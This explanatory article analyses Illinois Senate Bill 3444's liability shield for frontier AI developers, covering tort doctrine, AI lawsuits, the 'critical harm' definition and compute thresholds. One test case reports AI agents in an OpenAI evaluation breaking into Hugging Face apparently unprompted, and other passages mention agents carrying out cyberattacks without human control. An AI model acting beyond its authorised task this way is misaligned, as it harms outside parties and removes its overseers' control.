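# Illinois Senate Bill 3444 and its liability shield for frontier AI developers

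## What is SB 3444, and what law would it have changed?

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is a proposed state law that would limit the liability of companies developing the largest AI models. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February 2026. A developer of such a "frontier model" would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are, in brief, mass casualties or at least $1 billion of property damage that a model causes or materially enables. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The bill has not become law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record, last lists the bill's return to the Senate Committee on Assignments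 on 22 May 2026. Illinois enacted a different AI safety law that July.

The central clause of the bill takes liability away, so its effect depends on how much liability developers face without it.

### Suing over an injury in Illinois

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever is responsible for the injury. Much of it is common law, which judges have built up case by case. According to LegalFix, a legal information site, negligence claims in Illinois rest on common law principles and not on a particular statute.

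Suppose a company makes a gas camping stove, the valve leaks, and the resulting fire burns a customer. To win a negligence suit, the customer must prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, for example by skipping pressure tests that a careful manufacturer would run. The customer must also prove that the breach caused the fire and that they suffered damages, such as burns and hospital bills. Illinois courts divide causation into two parts. The skipped tests must have been a cause in fact of the fire, and a fire must be the kind of result a reasonable person would foresee from skipping them. Lawyers call the two parts together proximate cause.

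If the company ran every sensible test and one bad valve still got through, a negligence claim would fail because nobody was careless. A strict product liability claim could still succeed, because the customer would have to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* sorts defects into three types. A single bad valve is a manufacturing defect, a valve design that leaks in every unit is a design defect, and a missing label about using the stove inside a tent is a failure to warn. Customers often plead negligence and strict liability together.

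A victim has a harder case against a company when a criminal comes between the company and the injury. Suppose an arsonist buys the stove and uses it to burn down a neighbor's house, and the neighbor sues the manufacturer. One obstacle is that a party generally has no duty to protect someone from a third party's crimes. Terry Brennan's *On Duty* (2020), an Illinois lawyer's guide, explains this rule and lists four exceptions, including one for parties in a special relationship where the harm is foreseeable. According to an appellate opinion on the Illinois Courts site, a landlord who volunteers to provide security, and does it carelessly, can also be liable for the crime that results.

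The other obstacle is causation. *Abrams v. City of Chicago* (2004) arose after a 911 dispatcher told a woman in labor that she had no emergency. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the Illinois Supreme Court applied the rule that a defendant who merely provides a condition for an injury is not its legal cause if the injury results from a third party's later, independent and unforeseeable criminal or reckless act. Under that rule, the stove was only a condition, and the arson broke the chain of causation.

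Much depends on whether the arson was foreseeable. If the arsonist had described his plan to the company's help desk and the company had sent him more gas, the neighbor would have a much better case. Illinois judges let third-party cases go forward when the intervening event was predictable. After a car crashed through the front of a restaurant and injured a customer, an appellate court revived the customer's suit. The Illinois State Bar Association reports that the judges found a duty to protect customers from the foreseeable negligence of others and left proximate cause open for trial. According to the law firm WSHB's *Illinois Court Finds Restaurant May Be Liable for Vehicle Crash*, the judges did not think such an accident improbable enough to count as an unforeseeable intervening act. The driver was careless, not criminal, so the case is only a partial guide to the arson example. Shared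 blame also doesn't automatically clear a defendant. Under the jury instruction that Illinois courts used until August 2021, reproduced by the law firm Heyl Royster, a third person's share of the blame was no defense if the defendant's own negligence was also a proximate cause.

The last distinction, which the bill depends on, concerns the company's state of mind. The stove company is negligent if it did not know its valves leaked but would have found out by taking reasonable care. It is reckless if its managers read test reports showing the leaks, understood the danger and shipped the stoves anyway. It acts intentionally if it wants the fire, for instance if it rigs a stove to burn down a rival's warehouse. A customer who can show only that the company skipped the tests wins under a negligence standard but loses under a recklessness standard. To prove recklessness, the customer needs evidence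 of what people inside the company knew, which is usually in the company's own files.

The ordinary rule for very dangerous activities can be stricter than negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a test of intent or recklessness is uncommon for companies engaged in such activities, because the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter in those cases (*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026).

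### How courts have applied these rules to AI

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have been slow to treat software as one. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory is that software is not a product. The Dispatch explains that a product is typically a tangible good, which excludes ideas, information and words. Courts used this reasoning to reject claims over the video game Mortal Kombat and the roleplaying game Dungeons & Dragons, in suits about a homicide and a suicide, because the claims arose from the games' ideas and expression. These rulings are a problem for anyone suing over a chatbot, because its output is mostly words.

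The best-known departure is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit in a Florida federal court by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long use of the chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Conway refused to dismiss the case. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The company had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

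*Garcia* has limited weight as precedent. Conway was deciding whether the complaint could proceed, a stage when judges take the plaintiff's allegations as true. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits, and it treats the product question as still open. A Florida trial court's ruling also does not bind Illinois judges.

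California courts may give a fuller answer. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over suicides, delusions and other psychological harm. By December there were 33 before Judge Ethan Schulman, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that most plead strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) describes a related argument that Google made in a May motion in a separate suicide case, that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable targets for product liability claims.

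Even if ChatGPT is a product, a defect in its design may be hard to identify. Plaintiffs in design cases often argue that a feasible alternative design would have prevented the injury. For a mechanical product, an engineer can point to a gasket that should have been thicker. The National Law Review contrasts this with a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that nobody can explain precisely why a generative model picks one word over another. Plaintiffs have mostly responded by challenging the safeguards around the model, citing failures such as not ending a conversation about suicide.

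Negligence claims depend less on whether something counts as a product, though the question can still matter. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, a verdict that SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* discusses. But in 2023 a California judge had dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

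The lawsuits closest to the bill's subject involve people who used a chatbot and then attacked others. In February 2026 a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families filed seven suits in April. Their central allegation is that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT is a defective product. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that students, teachers and others who were present filed thirty more complaints in September.

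OpenAI's answers to a similar set of suits, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, closely follow the doctrines above. The company argued that it had no way of knowing about the attack in advance and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It added in a later motion that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A court could accept any of these arguments, but one federal judge, Judge Seeborg, has indicated that harm to others needs its own analysis. In April 2026, the judge declined to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI while the state cases ran, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about. Daily Journal's *OpenAI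 federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* quotes the judge's reasoning that those risks may differ between self-harm and violence against others.

Public officials and advocacy groups are also using existing law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is making unfounded claims of safety, and that Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In November, four advocacy groups accused Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating a California business statute, citing cyberattacks that AI agents carried out without human control. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the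 Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks a court order rather than damages.

None of these plaintiffs needed a legislature to pass an AI liability law first. Plaintiffs in Illinois don't either, because ordinary negligence and product liability claims still apply to a defective AI tool, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out. SB 3444 would create no new ground for suing a developer over a catastrophe. Its key phrase, "shall not be held liable," matters only because a court might otherwise hold the developer liable, so the bill would narrow existing liability for critical harms. No one yet knows by how much, because the victims of an AI catastrophe might lose anyway on duty, causation or whether the AI counts as a product.

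### What a safe harbor does

A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet conditions set in advance. For example, a safe harbor for stove manufacturers might protect a company that publishes and follows a testing plan from liability for fires, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Without the safe harbor, the company could still use the plan in court as evidence of care, but a jury could decide that a careful manufacturer would have done more. The safe harbor would keep the jury from considering that question. It would also block a claim from a customer harmed by a single defective valve, even though that claim wouldn't require proof of carelessness.

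Legislators can reward precautions without going as far as SB 3444. A day after that bill was introduced, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3590, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). It would settle whether generative AI systems are products by defining them as such. It would supplement the common law of torts, and plaintiffs would still have to prove a lack of reasonable care. A company operating an AI system would get a rebuttable presumption that the product is not defective if the company documents its testing, reduces and discloses foreseeable risks, and takes certain other steps. An injured person could still win by producing enough evidence of a defect, whereas a plaintiff who could prove only negligence could not overcome SB 3444's liability shield.

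### The bill's six sections

SB 3444 runs to six pages, and its section numbers go up mostly in fives.

- Section 1 gives the Act its short title.
- Section 5 defines "artificial intelligence model," "critical harm," "developer" and "frontier model."
- Section 10 contains the liability shield and its two publication conditions. It waives those conditions when the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. It also lets a developer that has written a protocol qualify by accepting certain European Union requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. A developer that takes the federal route must certify the agreement to the state Attorney General.
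- Section 15 lists what the safety and security protocol must summarize, from testing procedures to cybersecurity, and permits redactions.
- Section 20 sets the contents of the transparency report, again with redactions.
- Section 25 ends the Act's application if the federal government adopts overlapping requirements for frontier developers. It also treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's substantially similar framework.

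## Which events count as a critical harm?

SB 3444 would protect developers only from liability for critical harms, so the reach of the protection depends on how Section 5 defines that term. The Illinois General Assembly's record lists no amendments, which means the definition as filed is the only one the bill has had. An event must meet three conditions, which can be called size, link and route:

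- At least 100 people die or suffer serious injury, or there is at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property."
- A frontier model caused the harm or "materially enabled" it.
- The harm came about by one of two routes: the making or use of a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon, or conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, developing a weapon of one of the four types with AI is not enough for a critical harm. The weapon must also cause 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If someone used a frontier model to make sarin and poisoned three people, that would not be a critical harm, and the three could sue the developer under ordinary Illinois law. Press summaries often miss this requirement. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from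 lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists a bad actor's use of AI to develop such a weapon as a critical harm in itself. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* makes the same mistake about a New York bill with the same structure, while PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reads the Illinois definition correctly. The mistake makes the shield look wider than it is, because it would extend the protection to weapons that hurt a few people or nobody.

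### Where the wording came from

The closest match to the Illinois definition is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. The wording is so similar, down to "damages to rights in," that the Illinois drafters almost certainly started from it. Open States (2025), a legislative tracker, dates the New York bill's passage to 12 June 2025. Many of the same phrases appear earlier in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists that bill as failed after the governor's veto.

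| | California SB 1047 (2024) | New York RAISE Act (June 2025) | Illinois SB 3444 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | 100 or more killed or seriously injured |
| Property | $500 million of damage, adjusted for inflation | $1 billion, "money or property" | $1 billion, "property" |
| Weapons | Must result in mass casualties | Must meet either threshold | Must meet either threshold |
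| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Separate route, which includes giving precise instructions | No separate route | No separate route |
| Human role in AI conduct | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "No meaningful human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" |
| Least culpable state of mind for the crime | Gross negligence | Gross negligence | Negligence |
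| Harm by a human wrongdoer | No special rule | Counts only under three conditions | No special rule |
| Publicly accessible information | Excluded | No exclusion | No exclusion |
| Effect of the definition | Triggers duties | Triggers duties | Triggers protection |

The last row of the table matters most. Under the RAISE Act as passed, a large developer had to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not deploy a model that created such a risk. The state attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act left the rights and remedies in other laws unchanged. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has since repealed the article containing this text and replaced it with a new one. SB 1047 would have required developers to include a means of shutting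 a model down and to take reasonable care against critical harms.

A broader definition meant more work and risk for developers under those two bills, but under SB 3444 it means fewer lawsuits against them. For example, New York counted an AI model's conduct only if the equivalent human crime required at least gross negligence, while Illinois accepts ordinary negligence. That change would have made the RAISE Act stricter, but in SB 3444 it extends the shield to more events. The term still creates some work for developers in Illinois, because their safety and security protocols must summarize how they test for critical harms, though only developers that want the protection need to write a protocol.

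The change of purpose also makes precision more important. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release only needs a rough estimate of whether it could contribute to something on the scale of 100 deaths. But a judge deciding whether the shield applies has to classify an event that has already happened, and the classification can depend on a single victim.

### The hundredth victim

Suppose an extremist uses a frontier model to work out how to make a nerve agent, then releases the agent in a Chicago train station. A careful developer would have run a test that showed the model would help with this, but this developer didn't, and it had never committed to such a test in its published protocol. The developer was careless but not reckless, and it published and followed everything SB 3444 requires.

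An event that kills or seriously injures 99 people and causes little property damage is not a critical harm, so SB 3444 would not block the victims and their families from suing for negligence. They would still face the problems of duty and causation that arise when a criminal's actions come between a company's conduct and an injury.

If one more person on the platform inhaled enough of the gas to damage her lungs permanently, the attack would count as a critical harm. The developer would then not be liable for negligence to any of the 100 victims, even though the weapon and the developer's carelessness were the same. If each claim were worth $5 million, the developer's potential liability would be $495 million with 99 victims and zero with 100.

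The RAISE Act as passed would not have reduced a developer's liability when an event counted as a critical harm. The developer would have had to notify the state within 72 hours, and victims would have kept any claims they had.

The drop would also give both sides in court unusual incentives. Defendants normally argue that fewer people were hurt, and less badly. But a developer facing 99 serious injuries and one borderline case would want the borderline case to count as serious, and the other 99 victims would want it excluded.

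A lower threshold would not help victims either. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025), defines catastrophic risk using harm to more than 50 people, and SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, also has a 50-person threshold. In a law that imposes duties, a threshold of 50 is stricter than one of 100, but in SB 3444 it would make the developers' liability shield start at half as many victims.

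### Counting people and damage

Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 30 deaths and 70 serious injuries would meet the threshold of 100. The bill does not define "serious injury," so it is less clear whether a broken arm would count or whether the injury must be physical. The bill does not use the word "bodily," and some plaintiffs now suing OpenAI in California allege delusions and other psychological harm. If a judge counted witnesses with severe psychological trauma, an attack with 40 physical casualties could pass 100.

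The bill also has no rule for adding up victims. Suppose a model gives the same recipe for a chemical weapon to four poisoners who have never met, and each seriously injures 30 people. A developer could argue that this is one critical harm with 120 victims, because the definition counts people harmed by "a frontier model" and does not require a single incident. The victims could answer that the definition refers to the creation or use of "a" weapon, so each attack counts separately. SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem, for cyberattacks only, by referring to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks."

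The bill sets no time limit for counting victims. A person exposed to a nerve agent might develop serious lung disease a year later and become the hundredth victim after some of the others had already won their cases. The bill does not address what would happen to those judgments. The victims also don't have to be in Illinois, so an attack that injured one person in Chicago and 99 in Toronto could qualify.

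It is not always clear which losses count toward the property threshold. A factory that burns down clearly counts, and theft also interferes with an owner's rights, even when nothing breaks. Money drained from bank accounts is harder to classify because New York's text covered rights in "money or property" and the Illinois drafters left out "money." A developer could argue that money is a kind of property, so the omission changes nothing. A plaintiff could argue that drafters working from the New York text must have removed the word for a reason. It is also unclear whether profits that businesses lose during a blackout count, since the businesses may still own everything they owned before.

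An event needs to meet only one of the two thresholds, but nothing in the text lets a developer combine them. An event with 60 serious injuries and $700 million of property damage would meet neither. The dollar figure in SB 3444 is fixed, so rising prices would gradually bring more events under the shield. SB 1047 would have adjusted its figure for inflation every year.

### What it means to "materially enable" a harm

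Suppose a terrorist making a chemical weapon uses a frontier model for three tasks. The model translates an email to a supplier, repeats a reaction found in any university chemistry textbook, and spends two weeks helping to find out why the synthesis keeps failing. The troubleshooting would very likely count as material help, and the translation probably would not. The textbook reaction might or might not count.

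SB 3444 lacks two exclusions that SB 1047 contained. The first covered harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources, such as a textbook. The second covered harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause the harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 contains similar exclusions.

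Under the RAISE Act as passed, a harm that a person inflicted counted as the result of a developer's activities only if three things were true. The activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This is close to the proximate cause test that Illinois judges already use. SB 3444 omits these conditions, so harm by a criminal whom nobody could have foreseen might still be a critical harm under the bill. The omission would matter little in practice, because the developer would probably win such a case on causation anyway.

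In most lawsuits, the link between the model and the harm would be the easiest condition for a developer to meet. To sue the developer, a victim has to argue that the model contributed to the harm. The developer can deny this but argue that the shield applies if the judge disagrees. The victim would then have to explain how the model contributed enough to make the developer liable without materially enabling the harm.

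### Weapons, and crimes without a human

The weapons route is the clearer of the two. It covers harm to property as well as people, so a radiological bomb that injures 20 people but contaminates $2 billion of buildings would qualify. SB 1047's weapons clause required mass casualties, so it would not have covered that bomb. "Creation" also covers accidents before a weapon is used, such as the escape of a home-made pathogen. A leak from a laboratory doing vaccine research would not qualify by this route, however many people it killed, because the laboratory was not making a weapon. Guns and ordinary explosives are not on the list of weapons.

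Any other event has to qualify through the route for autonomous conduct, which is poorly drafted. The text refers to a harm that comes about through "engaging in conduct that: (A) acts with no meaningful human intervention." This wrongly makes "conduct" the subject of "acts," when it should be a person or machine. The California and New York bills already had that mistake, but they specified "an artificial intelligence model engaging in conduct." SB 3444 adds a second mistake by omitting the model, so the text no longer says who or what engages in the conduct.

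A judge could resolve most of this ambiguity. The conduct must be something that would be a crime "if committed by a human," so the actor is presumably not human, and PPC Land takes it to be the frontier model. But a frontier model could write the code for a smaller AI agent that then shuts down a hospital network, and it is unclear whether the smaller agent would count as the actor under the Illinois wording. New York's wording allows any AI model to be the actor, as long as the developer's frontier model materially enabled the harm.

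The bill also doesn't define "no meaningful human intervention." An attack on a hospital would qualify under this route if an agent launched it without being told to, but not if a hacker approved every command. It is less clear whether the attack would qualify if someone ordered it and then left the agent unsupervised. If "intervention" means stepping into something already under way, the original order doesn't count and the attack qualifies. But one could also argue that choosing the target is meaningful human intervention, so the attack doesn't qualify. SB 1047's phrase, "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision," would have covered this case more easily.

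The autonomous route also includes conduct that would amount to soliciting or "aiding and abetting" a crime, which creates perhaps the most important uncertainty in the definition. Suppose a chatbot explains to a man how to build a truck bomb, and the bomb kills 150 people. A human plans and carries out the attack, which seems to rule out the autonomous route. But a developer could argue that the relevant conduct is the chatbot's help, since no employee reviewed the answers and a human who gave them while knowing the plan could be an accomplice. IAPP summarized the New York bill similarly, as covering models that could help a person commit a foreseeable crime.

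The victims could reply that the bomber typed the questions, which is human intervention. They could also argue that if a chatbot's help with any crime were enough, the weapons route would be almost redundant, because helping someone build a nerve agent for an attack is also aiding a crime. Judges usually avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. The victims' reading is probably the better one, but the text doesn't settle the matter. If a court accepted the developer's reading, the shield would extend to bombings, shootings and human-led cyberattacks that were large enough.

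The requirement of a crime also has the strange effect that a developer could be shielded when its model behaves badly but not when it behaves better. Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant without supervision opens the wrong valve, and the escaping gas kills 120 people. To decide whether this is a critical harm, a judge must ask whether a human operator who did the same thing would have committed a crime. If the agent ignored a series of alarms, a human who did that might be guilty of reckless or negligent homicide. The event would then be a critical harm, and the developer could use the shield. If a broken gauge misled the agent, a human in its place would have committed no crime, so there would be no critical harm and no shield. The families could then sue the developer under ordinary law, though they might struggle to prove fault or a defect.

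### Four test cases

The table applies the definition to one invented event, one type of event that has already led to lawsuits, and two incidents from 2026.

| Event | Size | Link | Route | Critical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist makes a biological weapon with a frontier model's help, and 300 people die or suffer serious injury | Met | Met, if the help was material | Met, through the weapon | Yes |
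| A person dies by suicide after long use of a chatbot | Not met | Depends on the case | Unclear | No |
| Human hackers steal about $6.3 billion of cryptocurrency from Binance | Probably met | Unknown | Probably not met | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation | Not met on the known facts | Probably met | Probably met | No |

The definition fits a biological weapon attack best. But an attack that exposed 300 people and made only 80 seriously ill would not count as a critical harm unless it also caused at least $1 billion in property damage.

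A single suicide is far below the bill's threshold for a critical harm, so SB 3444 would not have affected a suit like *Garcia*, the Florida case over a 14-year-old's death. To claim the shield, a developer would have to persuade a judge to add together 100 or more unconnected deaths and show that encouraging a suicide is the kind of criminal conduct the bill covers. Munis reports that a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if their model caused a child's death or injury, including through self-harm.

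The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, is harder to classify. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies attribute the theft to a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives the exchange's account. In June, an engineer downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. In September, a second engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. They began moving the money out nine days later.

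The theft is large enough if stolen cryptocurrency counts as damage to rights in property, which seems likely. Binance says about $2.85 billion has been frozen, but excluding that money, the loss is still well over $1 billion.

Much less is known about the link. Public accounts do not name the model behind the internal tool, so there is no way to tell whether it was a frontier model or how much it helped. The hackers may also have used AI elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe such groups use AI to research targets and deceive people, but this concerns their general methods and does not identify a model in this case.

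The route is probably missing, whichever model was involved. People spent months preparing the theft and used the AI tool as one step in their own plan. Even the laundering, of about 40,000 transactions, was probably automated with human oversight rather than done by an AI agent, according to an analyst Greig quotes. A developer could argue aiding and abetting, but a hijacked tool resembles an employee whom thieves have tricked, and such an employee is not normally an accomplice. If the route is missing, Binance could sue the tool's developer for negligence and SB 3444 would make no difference.

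In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People set up the evaluation, but if nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, their conduct fits the autonomous route well, because a human who deliberately broke into a company's computers would be committing a crime. OpenAI's models also probably meet the bill's thresholds for a frontier model. But the incident was too small to count as a critical harm, since there are no reports of deaths or injuries, or of property damage anywhere near $1 billion. If the agents had destroyed $1 billion of property belonging to Hugging Face's customers, the break-in would probably have counted, and OpenAI could have claimed the shield if it met the bill's other conditions.

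## Which models and companies would it have covered?

A developer can use the shield only if a frontier model caused or materially enabled the harm. Based on published estimates, five American companies have probably trained a frontier model, but it is unclear whether any Chinese company has.

The Illinois General Assembly's text defines an artificial intelligence model as a "component of a system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A frontier model is an AI model that either "is trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations" or "has a compute cost that exceeds $100,000,000." A developer is any person or organization that has trained or begun to train a frontier model.

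A model has to meet only one of the two tests, because SB 3444 joins them with "or." California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as passed used the same two figures, but a model trained from scratch had to exceed both. Requiring only one would have made SB 3444's shield available to more companies.

### Counting operations

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI.) Outsiders usually estimate the total for a training run with a short formula:

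operations = 6 x parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, training performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the error.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 x (4 x 10^11) x (4 x 10^13), or 9.6 x 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the threshold. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take the model over it.

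Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.8 x 10^24 operations. Putting all 235 billion into the formula would give a figure more than ten times too high.

### What 10^26 operations cost

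Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory do about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision long common in training. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second is more realistic. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the computation would cost about $139 million.

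A company paying those prices would therefore meet the cost test first, spending $100 million by the time it had used 7.2 x 10^25 operations. The 400-billion-parameter model above would cost about $133 million, so it would be a frontier model even though it doesn't meet the operations test. A company would reach both thresholds at the same time only if a chip-hour cost $1.44.

Two dollars an hour was a fair price for renting an H100 in 2025, but it is low now. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the one-year contract price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for AI agents and open models used up the spare capacity. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53.

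Newer chips cost more per hour but less per operation. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, according to AI Chip Wars (2026), so at the same efficiency it would perform roughly 9 x 10^14 useful operations per second. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a B200 rental price of $3.68 an hour, and its *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost at about $1.73 an hour for a large cloud company that owns the chips.

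| Chip and price | Per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $118 million |
| H100, the example above | $2.00 | $139 million |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $163 million |
| H100, completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $190 million |
| H100, advertised median, October 2026 | $3.53 | $245 million |
| B200, rented, 2026 | $3.68 | $114 million |
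| B200, cost to a large cloud company that owns it, July 2026 | $1.73 | $53 million |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, for the same amount of arithmetic. Lower precision widens the gap further, because the bill counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed.

A company with its own B200s could train the 400-billion-parameter model for about $51 million, so the model would pass neither test. The company would have a reason to train it on the missing 1.7 trillion tokens, because that would make the shield available for only about $2 million more.

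As training costs fall over several years, the operations test should cover models that the cost test doesn't. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, averaged over all AI chips sold, and that over the longer run it has doubled every two and a half years. If training costs followed those trends, a run that costs $139 million today would cost between $19 million and $35 million in five years. Every model that cost $100 million would by then be far above 10^26 operations, so the cost test would cover no additional models, while the operations test would cover companies with much smaller budgets. Rental prices rose during 2026, however, so costs won't fall smoothly.

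### The companies that pass

The threshold would likely reach OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to a list from Wired that PPC Land repeats. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names the same five as the largest frontier developers, with xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI. The published evidence is much better for some of these companies than for others.

| Company | Published estimate | Frontier model? |
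|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 3, 4.6 x 10^26 operations; Grok 4, 5 x 10^26 and about $500 million | Yes, on both tests |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, about $200 million before later training | Yes, on cost |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 x 10^26 | Probably |
| Google | None for its recent Gemini models | Almost certainly |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 x 10^25; none for its Muse models | Probably |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, 1.5 x 10^25 | Not this model |
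| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 x 10^24 | Not this model |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, 5.8 x 10^24 | Not this model |

The operation counts come from Epoch AI's table of leading models and its older list of models above 10^25 operations. The dollar figures are rough and come from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Most of the operation counts are uncertain. Epoch AI labels its figures for Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 speculative. It thinks Opus 4 probably took between 5 x 10^25 and 2 x 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the count from the model's test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

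Most of the closed models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, have no published estimate. It would still be surprising if the biggest ones did not qualify. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than $100 million a day, although much of it pays for running models rather than training them.

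The number of models is harder to estimate than the number of companies. Only three models in Epoch AI's two lists are estimated to exceed 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. That projection came before GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, so 30 may be too high for the operations test. The cost test would add some models that fall a little short of 10^26. The projection also counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, whereas a court might count each release.

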